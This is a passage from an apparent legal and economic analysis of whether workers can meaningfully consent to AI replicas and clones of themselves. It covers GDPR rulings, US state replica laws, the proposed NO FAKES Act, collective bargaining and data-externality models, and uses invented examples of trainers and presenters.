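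Whatever the company lawfully did with the data before the trainer withdrew consent remains lawful. After that, the company must stop using the data, and must delete it unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. The one-year term in clause B would therefore not bind the trainer in the way an ordinary contract does. A company that has paid for twelve videos could lose the right to make or show them in the third month. That uncertainty is a good reason for employers to look for a ground other than consent.

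### Using the data without consent

An employer can use staff data without consent if it needs the data to carry out the employment contract, as it needs bank details to pay wages, or if a law requires it, as tax law often does. The most flexible ground for doing so is the employer's "legitimate interests". To rely on this, the employer must show that the use is necessary and proportionate, choose the least intrusive method, balance its own interests against the rights of its staff, and tell them what it is doing.

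Under the GDPR, a worker can object to a use that rests on legitimate interests, and the employer must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the worker's. This is weaker than a right to refuse, because the employer first decides whether its own reasons are good enough. The rule that protects workers from consenting under pressure can therefore leave them without a right to refuse.

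How much that matters depends on the kind of replica the employer wants. A company would struggle to argue that it needs a payroll clerk's face in an advertisement, since it could hire an actor or use a synthetic performer. It could more easily defend cloning a departing engineer, because it has a real interest in keeping what the engineer knows and already holds the engineer's messages. The engineer could answer that handover notes would serve the same purpose and intrude less. The Article 29 Working Party also warned employers against reusing data for unrelated purposes, such as judging staff performance from security footage, and the engineer could argue that the messages were not written to train a copy.

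An employer cannot fall back on these grounds once consent fails. It has to choose one before collecting the data and tell the workers which it is. The EDPB calls it "fundamentally unfair" to ask for consent while really relying on another ground.

### How Greece and Germany have applied the rules

The Greek data protection regulator applied that principle to the accounting firm PwC after a complaint that staff at its Greek business services company had to consent to the use of their personal data. The regulator ruled that consent in employment could not be regarded as freely given, because of the clear imbalance between the parties (Hellenic DPA, 2019). It also found that the company did not need consent, because it was using the data to carry out employment contracts, comply with the law and run the business, and that it had never told employees these were its real grounds.

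The company had also asked employees to sign a statement that the data it held was relevant and appropriate to their employment. The regulator ruled that this shifted the company's duty to comply onto its staff. It fined the company €150,000, against a yearly turnover of about €42 million, and gave it three months to correct its practices.

The ruling required PwC to be honest with its staff about its legal ground for using their data, though the company could keep using much of the data without their consent once it named the right ground. But the Hellenic DPA also said that when consent is the only ground available, an employer is absolutely prohibited from using the data if the employee refuses or withdraws consent. On that reasoning, a Greek employee could block a replica of themselves that the company had no other legal ground to use.

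German law more readily accepts that an employee can consent freely. Section 26(2) of the Federal Data Protection Act requires courts to consider the employee's dependence and the circumstances in which they consented. Under the section, consent may be voluntary if the employee gains a legal or economic advantage, or if employer and employee want the same thing. A fair fee for a replica would therefore count in the employer's favour.

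German courts had already taken this approach to pictures of staff. In February 2015 the Federal Labour Court decided the case of a man who had agreed in writing that his employer, an air-conditioning and refrigeration company with about thirty staff, could film him for its publicity. He was recognisable twice in the video. After leaving the company he withdrew his consent, and the company took the video down a couple of months later. The court held that his consent had not ended with his job and that he needed a plausible reason to withdraw it, which he had not given. Two months earlier, in a related case, the court had said that employees can in principle decide freely about their images even within an employment relationship.

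Those judgments came before the GDPR, which lets people withdraw consent without giving a reason. They also concerned footage of things the man had really done. In 2023 a regional labour court in Baden-Württemberg awarded €10,000 to a former employee whose company kept using photographs and video of him in its advertising for months after he left. A replica that makes new statements for a former employer seems at least as intrusive.

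### The British bill

Britain kept the GDPR's definition of consent after leaving the European Union. In 2020 the law firm Birketts reported that the British regulator's guidance took the European position on consent to employers. Onwurah's proposed ban on making digital twins without explicit consent would build on the GDPR definition, with exemptions for purposes such as educational research.

She aims the bill at technology platforms that model their users, and her outline does not mention employers. The bill could still affect them, because her provisional definition of a digital twin covers both replicas and clones. Consent would have to be freely given, so the regulators' doubts about whether employees can consent freely would apply. The bill would also go further than the GDPR. If explicit consent were the only lawful way to make a digital twin, an employer could no longer rely on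 its legitimate interests to clone an engineer, and the engineer would have a veto.

The bill is a long way from becoming law. Onwurah introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech arguing for a new law. The UK Parliament's page for the *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) describes it as regulating software that models a person's "preferences or behaviours". When the page was last updated, on 10 September, the bill was at its second reading stage, the first at which MPs debate a bill in full.

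### Limits on what a worker can sign away

The American law professor Jennifer Rothman thinks that some transfers of the right of publicity should be impossible even if the person agreed to them freely. Many US states recognise this right, which lets people control commercial uses of their name, likeness or voice. Courts and scholars often describe it as property that its owner can sell outright. Rothman (2012), in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity*, argues that it should be transferable only to a limited extent, because the buyer gains control over a living person's identity. She relates it to other things whose sale troubles the law, including organs, blood and babies.

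Under this approach a worker could still permit particular uses and be paid for them, but could not hand over the right itself. Clause B would be acceptable if the company dropped the threat, but Clause C would be hard to defend however willingly the trainer signed, because the rights it grants are permanent. The argument therefore applies even when a worker signs voluntarily but underestimates what the rights will be worth in ten years.

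Reality television producers have already asked contestants to sign over the rights to their names, likenesses and life stories in order to take part, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The blog adds that if such rights are fully transferable, parents could sign away their children's rights, and the children would have no legal way to get them back as adults.

AI has made the question more urgent. *Copyrighting People* (Rothman, 2025) describes publicity rights and copyright as converging, and questions whether copyright is the best model for digital replicas. Copyright owners routinely sell their rights outright, and Rothman wants to prevent people from doing the same with their identities. According to the Authors Alliance, the US Copyright Office has similarly suggested limiting how far people can transfer rights over their digital replicas. The Alliance supports this because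 companies may otherwise persuade people to sign unfavourable long-term deals. Onwurah's outline, however, cites a Tennessee law as an international example, and notes that the rights it creates are "freely assignable".

### Whether workers lose a paid choice

Defenders of signed and paid agreements object that rules like these take a choice away from the people they are supposed to help. An adult may want the money and understand the terms, but their signature does not count because of who their employer is.

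For workers who already have a job, the European rules do less to prevent paid consent than the objection suggests. The EDPB does not rule out incentives. In one of its examples, a shopper who withdraws consent to personalised discounts goes back to receiving the general ones, and the Board finds no detriment because the shopper has lost only the incentive. A fee for clause B on top of a guaranteed salary would probably pass for the same reason. The rules hardly affect the voice artist, who has customers rather than an employer.

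Applicants lose something under the European rules. Someone with a thin CV might gladly agree to a replica to beat a stronger candidate, but a company could not safely rely on that agreement. The advantage would disappear once every applicant offered a replica, but applicants would still lose something, because a company that saves money with replicas might hire more people or pay them better.

The objection is strongest where an employer can use the data without consent. If a company may build a clone from an engineer's messages by citing its legitimate interests, the engineer can't veto the clone or charge for it. Someone who cares about workers' choices should dislike that as much as a forced signature. The remedy would be to require consent for replicas and clones and to protect workers who refuse. Onwurah's bill might do both if Parliament added a ban on retaliation.

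A permitted incentive can also turn into a penalty over time. Suppose a company pays a yearly fee to everyone who agrees to a replica, and then stops giving general pay rises. After five years, a trainer who refused earns much less than colleagues, although the company never cut that trainer's pay. To decide whether the trainer lost an incentive or was punished, a regulator would have to estimate what the company would have paid everyone if it had never asked for replicas. This estimate is a baseline much like Nozick's, except that the employer has the burden of proving it.

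## State laws that set conditions for consent

Under digital replica laws in California, New York and Illinois, a judge checks whether the agreement described what the company would do with the replica and whether the worker had a lawyer or a union. The judge does not have to decide whether the worker felt free to refuse, or what their pay would have been if the employer had never asked.

Supporters of such laws think the right procedure can make an individual worker's consent valid even when an employer asks, as long as the worker knows what the deal is or has someone to bargain for them. They don't think a signature is enough by itself, because people sign terms they haven't understood and had no help negotiating.

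### Why California acted

The California law followed the Hollywood strikes of 2023. The studios had proposed that performers consent to replicas at "initial employment", and SAG-AFTRA feared that producers would scan its members once and reuse the scans in other contexts without paying them again. In *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee worried about actors signing away rights "without fully appreciating the terms or consequences". The bill's author told the committee that some entertainment contracts already granted full use of a performer's voice and likeness forever.

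SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill and asked that any such agreement be based on informed consent. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, also supported it. The Assembly passed it 62 to 0, and the committee received no timely opposition. The studios may have had little reason to oppose it, since they had already negotiated replica terms with the union.

The law covers any agreement between an individual and another person "for the performance of personal or professional services", so it applies to staff trainers as well as actors, and to contractors as well as employees.

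### The shared test

California's rule is in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*. New York's is section 5-302 of its General Obligations Law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025). Both took effect in January 2025. Illinois passed its version in August 2024 and changed it from 1 January 2026 through the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0282*. The three tests are nearly the same. A replica clause is unenforceable only if all of these are true:

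- The clause allows a replica of the worker's voice or likeness to do work that the worker would otherwise have done in person.
- The clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the replica's intended uses.
- The worker had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose collective agreement expressly addresses replicas.

New York's law voids a digital replica clause only if it meets all three conditions, as Lopez, Kelley and Mantrala tell employers in *New York's Digital Replica Law and its Impact on Artificial Intelligence*. The rest of the contract stands even when the clause is void, so a trainer who successfully challenges a replica clause keeps the job and its other terms.

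All three states also excuse some vague clauses. A clause without a proper description can still be enforced if the uses are consistent with the contract for the worker's services and with the "fundamental character" of the photography or soundtrack as recorded. None of the laws defines that phrase. The exception would probably let a film studio correct a line of dialogue in a scene the actor had already shot. The Illinois General Assembly's *Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act* of 2024 had no such exception at first, so Illinois employers can now defend a vague clause more easily.

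### The trainer's three clauses

Suppose the invented trainer signed all three clauses without being represented by a lawyer or a union. Clause A lets a replica record videos that the trainer would otherwise have recorded, and "for any purpose" does not describe a particular use, so the clause meets all the conditions for being unenforceable.

The company would then turn to the exception for vague clauses. If it used the replica only to make more training videos of the same sort, it could argue that this fitted both the job and the original recordings. That argument would be much weaker for an advertisement, or for a video in which the replica announced redundancies. Clause A may therefore fail for the uses that would surprise the trainer most, but still let the company make the training videos that take away the trainer's work.

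It is also unclear how the exception applies to clauses like this. The uses must be consistent with the terms of the contract, but clause A may itself be one of those terms, and every use is consistent with a contract that allows any purpose. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would leave the phrase about fundamental character as the only limit on uses.

Clause B names the twelve videos, which is probably a reasonably specific description, so the clause remains valid. The manager's hint that the trainer will lose work by refusing makes no difference under any of the three laws. To challenge the clause because of that hint, the trainer would have to use the general law on unfairly obtained contracts.

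Clause C, the severance clause, does not describe any uses of the replica. But the laws apply to agreements for the performance of services, and the company could argue that a severance agreement ends the trainer's services. It could also argue that someone who has left would not have recorded any videos in person. The trainer could reply that they would still be recording videos if the company had not decided to use a replica. If the company's argument succeeded, the laws would protect workers who share their work with a replica but not those it has replaced.

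### Information or representation

A description of the uses tells the worker what they are agreeing to. A lawyer or union can do that too, and may also get better terms. Covington's *California Passes Digital Replica Legislation as Congress Considers Federal Approach* (2024) presents the description and representation by a lawyer or union as alternatives, and either one satisfies the test in all three states. Consent is therefore enforceable when a worker has a precise description but nobody to negotiate for them, and also when a worker's lawyer negotiated and then accepted "for any purpose".

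There is a reasonable case for letting either a lawyer or a clear description suffice. A lawyer who accepts broad wording may have obtained a higher fee for the worker in return, and an adult with a clear description can decide whether the money is worth it. If the law required both, people would need a lawyer for every small job, and the fee for twelve training videos might not cover the lawyer's bill.

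But if the company rejects every change the lawyer proposes, the worker still has to sign or lose the job. A lawyer's involvement is therefore better evidence that the worker understood the terms than that the worker could have refused them.

In *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence*, Glukhov (2024) asks whether it is enough for a lawyer to negotiate a replica addendum if the worker had no lawyer for the main contract. The answer is probably yes, because the California law requires only that counsel negotiated the replica rights. But the worker may have lost most of their bargaining power by signing the main contract first.

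The union condition is looser still. The collective agreement has to address replicas expressly, but it can set any terms for them. A single sentence letting the employer make whatever replicas it likes would seem to be enough. The Hollywood agreements contain much more, but a weak union's agreement would count equally. Glukhov points out that the performers' unions have in effect become responsible for policing replicas, because their members lose the protection of section 927.

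Some state lawmakers want to go further. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* lists mandatory legal counsel for replica agreements among the new provisions in this year's legislation. Under such a rule, employers could no longer comply by relying on a description alone, as most employers of ordinary staff probably do now.

### How the three texts differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
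|---|---|---|---|
| How close the copy must be | Highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person | So close that a layperson could not readily tell it from the real voice or likeness | So realistic that a reasonable observer would believe the person performed |
| Forms covered | Sound recordings, images, audiovisual works and transmissions | Any digital simulation of a voice or likeness | Sound recordings and audiovisual works |
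| What must accompany a lawyer | Clear and conspicuous commercial terms in a document the worker signs or initials | Ambiguous wording about clear, separately signed terms | Licensing terms in a written agreement |
| New performances covered | Those recorded from 1 January 2025 | No date in the section | Those recorded from 1 January 2026 |

The two states' definitions differ in how closely a replica must resemble the person, which could matter for cheap avatars. If an avatar of a trainer is made from one photograph, colleagues might recognise the trainer immediately but also see from its movements that the video is synthetic. California's definition could cover that avatar because people can identify the trainer, while New York's may not because a layperson could tell the avatar from the real person. California's bill used New York's wording in June 2024, but the legislature replaced it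 before the bill became law.

New York's law voids a replica clause only if certain conditions are met, and the one about lawyers is awkwardly worded. It requires that the individual "was not" represented by a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights "and the licensing terms are not stated clearly and conspicuously" in a document that the worker signs or initials separately. Under a literal reading, a worker without a lawyer meets this condition only if the terms were also not presented this way. An employer could then save a vague clause by printing it in large type and having the worker initial it, because "any purpose, permanently, for $500" states the licensing terms clearly but barely describes the uses.

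The second "not" looks like a mistake, and the drafters more likely meant what California's law says, that a lawyer's involvement keeps a clause enforceable only if its terms are also clear. Lopez and colleagues summarise the condition as whether the worker had a lawyer or a union and don't mention clear terms. A court that followed the literal text would give New York workers noticeably less protection than Californians have.

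California and Illinois treat older agreements differently. In California, protection depends on when the company records the replica's performance, so a trainer who signed clause A in 2019 could still challenge a replica video recorded today. The Illinois Act applies only to agreements made after it took effect on 9 August 2024, so it would not protect the same trainer.

The California and Illinois laws also do not affect any "exclusivity grants" in the contract. If the trainer had promised not to license their voice to anyone else, that promise could survive even though the company could no longer enforce its right to make the replica.

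Neither Glukhov nor Lopez and colleagues cite a court ruling under these laws, and it is unclear whether any court has interpreted one. Glukhov expected judges to settle several questions, including whether a mediocre guitarist's replica that plays brilliantly is doing work the guitarist "would otherwise have performed in person".

### Clones of how someone works

None of the three laws covers an employee clone that only writes text. All three concern a voice or a likeness, and a program that reviews code as a particular engineer would reproduces neither. The Illinois General Assembly's *815 ILCS 550/5* defines generative AI to include software that produces essays and short answers, but it defines a digital replica as a realistic performance in a sound recording or audiovisual work.

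A court might therefore refuse to enforce clause A for new videos of the trainer's face, but the company could keep relying on it to build a clone from the trainer's emails without needing a description, a lawyer or a union. A European worker could still object under the GDPR.

### What a worker gains when a clause fails

The three laws contain no fines or damages. They take away the employer's contractual permission, and a worker who wants money must show that using the replica without permission broke another law. A California statute lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their voice or likeness without consent on products, or for advertising or selling. It would cover a replica in a television advertisement, but might not cover a fire-safety video shown only to staff. The trainer might then have to rely on the broader right of publicity that California's courts have developed. Glukhov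 thinks abuses will probably go unchecked whenever the person copied can't afford to sue.

The laws also do not stop an employer from rejecting an applicant or dismissing an at-will employee for refusing a replica. Section 927 of California's Labor Code does not prohibit employers from requiring workers to agree to one, though the legislature has written a stronger rule elsewhere in the code. That rule prohibits employers from requiring staff who live and work in California to take their legal claims to another state, unless a lawyer represented them in agreeing to it.

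Workers in Illinois might be able to challenge a dismissal for refusing an unlawfully vague clause. The Illinois law declares such clauses contrary to public policy, and most states let workers challenge dismissals on that ground. New York's law includes the same declaration, but New York does not recognise that ground. The argument would not help a worker who refused clause B, because nothing in these laws makes clause B contrary to public policy.

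### A stricter rule for fashion models

New York has a tougher law for models. Its Fashion Workers Act, most of which took effect on 19 June 2025, covers both employees and contractors. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a client must get a model's clear written consent before creating or using a digital replica, and the consent must state the scope, purpose, rate of pay and duration of use. A brand must ask again before using the replica in a later campaign that the consent didn't cover.

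Modelling agencies often hold a power of attorney that lets them agree to contracts for a model. Under the Act, that power can no longer cover replicas, and any earlier power of attorney that covered them became invalid when the Act took effect. The model has to consent separately, so an agency can't hide the permission in its standard paperwork.

The Act requires all four details, and hiring a lawyer does not excuse leaving any of them out. If the same rule covered trainers, clause A would fail because it states no pay, purpose or limit on use, and clause C would fail because it states a price and a duration but no purpose. The Act defines a replica more broadly than New York's general law does. The Act's definition covers significant computer-generated representations that recreate or replace a model's appearance or performance, even if no one would mistake them for the real thing.

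The Act gives models more ways to enforce their rights, though mostly against agencies. Lopez, Byrd and Hee explain in *How Does the New York State Fashion Workers Act Affect Industry Employers* that models can sue agencies for their losses. They can also recover up to the same amount again unless the agency shows it believed in good faith that it was obeying the law. The Act gives models no express right to sue their clients, the brands and shops that book them. Clients do face civil penalties of $3,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but these might be too small to matter to a large retailer.

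Agencies may not retaliate against a model who turns down a job because of a reasonable, good-faith concern that it would break the Act. The rule doesn't protect a model who turns down a complete and lawful written offer simply because they don't want a replica, and the client can book someone else.

New York's other recent changes help living workers less. Mondaq's *New York Legislation Requires Disclosure on AI Generated Performers in Advertising* describes two laws that the governor signed in December 2025. The first, which applies from 9 June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers in advertisements shown to New York audiences. A synthetic performer is not a copy of a recognisable person, so a company that replaces its trainer with one has nobody to ask for consent to a replica. The second law broadens the existing rules requiring consent from heirs and executors for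 replicas of the dead, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) explains.

### Proposals for a federal law

In July 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law against knowingly distributing unauthorised replicas. The law would protect everyone, not just celebrities (*Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2024). The Office had received more than 10,000 comments for its wider study of AI and copyright (*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1*, 2024).

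The Copyright Office recommended letting people license their digital replicas but not assign the right, meaning transfer it entirely. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Recommends Unassignable Federal Right to Digital Replicas* (2024) reports that the Office also recommended limiting licences to between five and ten years, because of the potential for abuse when the parties to an employment or talent contract have unequal power. Skadden's *Copyright Office Advocates for Federal 'Digital Replica' Law* (2024) notes that the ban on assignment, which the Office intended to protect people with little leverage or understanding, seems to take a decision away from them.

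The Office did not recommend extending the federal right to artistic style, so a law that followed its recommendations would be unlikely to help an engineer whose employer copies how they work.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that follows much of this advice, would give every individual a right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The person could not assign the right while alive, and creditors could not take it in a bankruptcy. A licence for a living adult would have to be in writing, carry the person's own signature and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The version introduced in May 2026 let an authorised representative sign instead, but a committee later removed that option for living adults.

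Under the federal bill, the licence could last up to ten years. A longer licence would be valid "only to the extent" that it kept within the limit, so a permanent one would apparently be cut to ten years rather than fail completely. Clauses A and C would still be invalid because they lack a description. Having a lawyer would not make them valid, although it could under the state laws. Clause B would pass because the bill has no rule about threats to a worker's job.

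The bill would do less for ordinary staff than for performers. A company would be liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public, which probably doesn't cover a training video kept on its internal network. Once a licence ran out, a trainer could stop the company making new videos, but the company could keep using recordings made under the licence as long as it kept to the terms.

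The NO FAKES Act is not yet law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected because of its possible effect on satire and other free speech, according to *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (Raw Story, 2026). The head of a major talent agency was still urging Congress to pass it on 21 November (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

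The limits on licences would not apply to a licence governed by a collective agreement that addresses digital replicas. A union could therefore agree to a licence longer than ten years, or to a loose description of the uses, even though neither would be valid if a member had agreed to it alone.

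## The view that workers should consent collectively

The NO FAKES bill would let a union accept replica terms that a member could not validly accept alone. Supporters of collective consent think unions should have this power because each worker who signs makes it harder for colleagues to refuse.

### Two presenters

In this invented example, Ruth and Owen present training videos for a company that makes twenty a year. Each records ten, and the company pays $1,000 for each video a presenter records in person. The company then offers each of them a flat $1,000 a year for permission to make and use a replica.

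If only Ruth signs, she keeps her ten videos and collects the fee. Her replica takes over six of Owen's videos and leaves him with four. If both sign, their replicas make ten of the twenty videos, and Ruth and Owen each record five and collect the fee.

| | Ruth earns | Owen earns | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signs | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Only Ruth signs | $11,000 | $4,000 | $15,000 |
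| Both sign | $6,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |

If Owen refuses, Ruth earns $11,000 by signing and $10,000 by refusing. If Owen signs, she earns $6,000 by signing and $4,000 by refusing. Signing pays her more whatever Owen does, and the same is true for Owen, so both sign. Each then earns $4,000 less than if both had refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Even if the company explained the terms perfectly, paid for a lawyer for each presenter and promised never to punish a refusal, Ruth and Owen would both still have reason to sign. They could promise each other to refuse, but each would gain by breaking the promise. A union can turn that promise into a contract that binds the company.

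The result depends on the numbers. If replicas let the company make forty extra videos in languages neither presenter speaks, both presenters might gain by signing. Even in the example, the company saves exactly what the presenters lose, and each presenter gets back the time it takes to record five videos.

A defender of individual consent can also point out that ordinary competition has the same effect. A presenter who offers to work for $800 takes jobs from one who charges $1,000, and nobody thinks the cheaper presenter's agreement is defective. Supporters of collective consent can accept the comparison, since unions have long tried to stop workers from undercutting each other. But a human presenter can only work so many days, whereas a replica could take over a whole department's videos.

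In 2025, the game *Fortnite* used an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice for Darth Vader. Jones, who had died the year before, had reportedly signed over the rights to his voice, according to the law firm Proskauer. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA welcomed the right of members and their estates to control such replicas, but objected on behalf of the actors who used to imitate Vader's voice in games. It filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on unions, accusing the production company of replacing union members' work without notice or bargaining. Jones's consent could not settle that complaint, because it was about other actors' work.

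### Charging as much for the replica as for the person

Suppose a union persuades the company to pay workers $1,000 for every video their replicas make. If only Ruth signs and her replica makes six of the videos Owen would have made, the company still pays $20,000, plus the cost of the software. It may want the replica anyway, because it can change a script without booking a studio, but it no longer saves money by using Ruth to undercut Owen. If both sign, each earns $10,000 again, half of it for videos they did not have to record. The Hollywood contracts include similar pay rules.

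Such a rule protects Owen less well if he refuses a replica. A company that prefers replicas for their convenience could still give six of his videos to Ruth's replica, leaving her with $16,000 and him with $4,000. To prevent that, the union would also have to limit how many videos replicas can make, or send part of the money to the presenters they displace.

The rule also hurts workers who want to sell their replicas cheaply. An unknown presenter might get work only by charging less than Ruth, and someone too ill to travel might accept $300 a video. A fixed price takes that choice away. It also gives the company a reason to use a synthetic performer instead and owe no presenter anything.

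### When other people's data gives you away

Economists have studied a similar problem with personal data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) describes an online platform that wants to buy data from two users. The platform values full information about each user at 1. The first user values their privacy at one-half, and the second values theirs at *v*. The two users resemble each other, with correlation ρ. The platform makes each of them a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

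The first user sells, because one-half is less than 1. The platform can then use that user's data to make predictions about the second. In the simplest case, where a user's own data reveals everything about them, the first user's data reveals a share ρ² of what the platform could learn about the second. If the correlation ρ is 0.9, that share is 81 per cent. The second user has only the other 19 per cent to protect and will sell for 0.19*v* instead of *v*. The second user's data also reveals information about the first, so the first user's price falls too. As the correlation approaches 1, both prices approach zero, even if the second user cares a great deal about privacy.

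This model fits employee clones quite well. Two engineers who have maintained the same system for years know many of the same things, and one engineer's message archive contains the other's replies. Once the company has built a clone from the first engineer's messages, the second has little left to withhold and can't charge much for what remains.

The model does not apply to face scans, because a scan of Ruth reveals nothing about Owen. Owen loses work because the company needs a presenter and has little preference about which one. His refusal is worth less once Ruth has signed, just as the second user's refusal is worth less once the first user has sold their data. In Owen's case, though, the cause is competition for work rather than leaked information.

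Anyone who has been handed a standard form by an employer is familiar with take-it-or-leave-it offers. The other main assumption, that users value privacy differently, matters less for Ruth and Owen. In the model, the market does most damage when someone who cares little about privacy exposes someone who cares a lot, and the inefficiency is limited when all users are alike. Ruth and Owen are alike but still lose $8,000 between them. The inefficiency can be limited despite this loss because Acemoglu and colleagues add up the gains and losses of users and platform together, and by that measure the company's saving cancels out the presenters' loss. Their work supports the claim that people sell consent for too little when others are selling, but does not show that replicas make society as a whole poorer.

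One worker's agreement to be cloned can also help coworkers. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) defines a "data externality" as the effect on one consumer of other consumers' decisions to share their data. The effect is negative if consumers learn nothing from each other's data, but engineers may learn a lot by questioning a colleague's clone. An account of how clones affect a team would have to include that benefit.

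Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms does not correct the low price of data, and may reduce the combined welfare of users and platforms. This finding counts against the reply that workers can look for an employer with better terms, at least where an employer could learn much the same information from someone else.

### When refusing looks suspicious

Employers may also draw conclusions about people who refuse. Peppet's *Unraveling Privacy* (2011) explains how this can force nearly everyone to disclose private information. It uses a standard example from economics, in which a buyer knows that a crate holds at most a hundred oranges but cannot open it before buying it. Sellers may stay silent but may not lie. A seller with a hundred oranges says so to get the full price. The buyer then assumes that any silent seller has fewer, so the seller with ninety-nine speaks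 up too, and so on down to the seller with one.

Peppet thought the same could happen to privacy. At first, drivers who let an insurer monitor their cars get a discount. Later, the insurer assumes that those who refuse are bad drivers. He doubted that disclosure under this pressure is truly voluntary, even though nobody is forced to disclose.

Signing a replica form doesn't prove that a worker is good at the job, and a worker may refuse for religious reasons, from fear of deepfakes, or because the fee is too low. Peppet accepts that people disclose less when others cannot draw a clear conclusion from silence. But he also notes that some people disclose early to show enthusiasm rather than quality, as students do when they apply early to a college. An employer could easily read a signature as loyalty and a refusal as a sign that the worker plans to leave. Refusing to be cloned may reveal more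 about ability, since a manager might suspect that an engineer who refuses has little knowledge worth copying.

Peppet discusses other limits on disclosure. Disclosure can stall when it is burdensome, but a worker can sign a form and supply a photograph in minutes. It can also stall when a seller might not know how many oranges are in the crate, but an employer knows that the worker received the form. Social norms are more promising. Peppet cites a study of about 3,000 college applicants who could choose whether to submit their scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonably good scores. The researchers suggested that these groups may share a norm against the test, which they see as biased. If presenters generally thought it normal to refuse a replica, an employer could infer little from any one refusal. A union is well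 placed to create such a norm.

Peppet doubts that a law against asking for information does much good, because people with something to gain will volunteer it. He thinks a law that forbids decision-makers to use the information works better. A 2008 American law, for example, stops health insurers from using genetic test results. A ban on asking for replicas would not stop ambitious applicants from offering them. A ban on considering a refusal in decisions about hiring, shifts or promotion would protect workers better, although employers can hide their reasons.

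He also predicts that people who gain by disclosing will oppose such rules, setting consumers against each other. Similarly, a popular presenter has little reason to support a rule that protects the rest of the department. Unions have to manage that conflict among their members, and American labour law lets them settle it by majority.

### What American law lets a union do

Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a union that wins a majority in a workplace becomes the exclusive representative of everyone in the group it bargains for, including those who voted against it. The employer must bargain with the union over pay, hours and working conditions. An employer that changes those terms without bargaining commits an unfair labour practice, as SAG-AFTRA accused the *Fortnite* company of doing. The employer must bargain in good faith but does not have to agree, and after a genuine deadlock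 it can usually impose its final offer.

The leading case on individual contracts is *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1944. From 1937 the J.I. Case Company offered each employee at its plant in Rock Island, Illinois, the same one-year contract, and about three-quarters of them accepted. Signing was not a condition of employment, and the company did not penalise those who declined. The employees voted for a union while contracts signed in August 1941 were still in force. The company refused to bargain over anything the contracts covered until they expired.

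The Court ruled against the company, even though nobody claimed that it had coerced workers into signing the contracts. It held that an employer cannot use individual contracts to delay bargaining, and that a worker cannot use one to waive a benefit of the collective agreement. Justice Robert Jackson compared the collective agreement to a railway's published rates, which apply to every customer regardless of any individual agreement.

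The rule could help the invented trainer, who signed clause A when hired, giving the company permission to make digital versions "for any purpose". If the trainer's colleagues later formed a union, the company could not refuse to discuss replicas on the ground that everyone had already signed. If the union then won a requirement for a written description of every use, the company could not use clause A to avoid it.

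J.I. Case also argued that some workers could get better terms alone, and that the law should let them. The Court replied that an individual's extra pay is often earned "at the cost of breaking down some other standard" that protects the group. Ruth's extra $1,000 for signing alone is an example. Jackson wrote that a worker who values their own bargaining position more than the group's can vote against the union, but "the majority rules". The Court left open whether an individual contract could sometimes add to a collective one.

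### Agreeing on behalf of someone else

Letting a majority decide what a company may do with one member's face is different from letting it set everyone's wages. Suppose a union represents a hundred employees, ten of them trainers, and the company offers everyone a 3 per cent rise if it may replicate the trainers. The other ninety would get the money and give up nothing. A majority might accept, and the deal would bind any trainer who voted no.

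Unions owe everyone they represent a duty of fair representation, but they breach it only if they act arbitrarily, discriminatorily or in bad faith. A union that honestly thought the pay rise outweighed the trainers' objections would probably have met that duty.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem over fingerprints. In the Seventh Circuit's *Fernandez v. Kerry, Inc* (2021), five former employees sued a company that had required staff to clock in by fingerprint since 2011. They said they had never given the consent that the Illinois biometric law requires. The company replied that their union might have consented for them, through a clause in the collective agreement giving management general control of the workplace. The appeals court held that only an arbitrator could decide whether the union had consented, and upheld the dismissal of the case.

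The employees then asked for arbitration, but under their agreement only the union could demand it, and the union had not. Nobody decided whether the union had consented. The Illinois Supreme Court later followed the same approach in a case about campus security workers, as Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) reports. In an earlier ruling involving airline workers, Judge Frank Easterbrook compared biometric data to drug testing, to which unions consent "on behalf of the whole bargaining unit", according to Biometric Update.

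The comparison works less well for replicas, because a fingerprint clock checks when someone arrives, whereas a replica makes a person appear to say things they never said. The Illinois law also expressly lets a "legally authorized representative" consent for a worker. Without a rule like that, it is hard to see how a vote could release the company from a duty it owes to an individual worker, just as patients on a hospital ward could not vote to authorise an operation on one of them.

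Supporters of collective consent can make a good case for dividing the decision between the union and its members. The union would set the price, the limits on use and the protection for those who refuse, since these affect everyone. Each member would still decide whether the company may copy them. The Supreme Court allowed for this in *J.I. Case* when it said that a collective agreement can be limited to minimum terms and leave other matters to individual bargaining.

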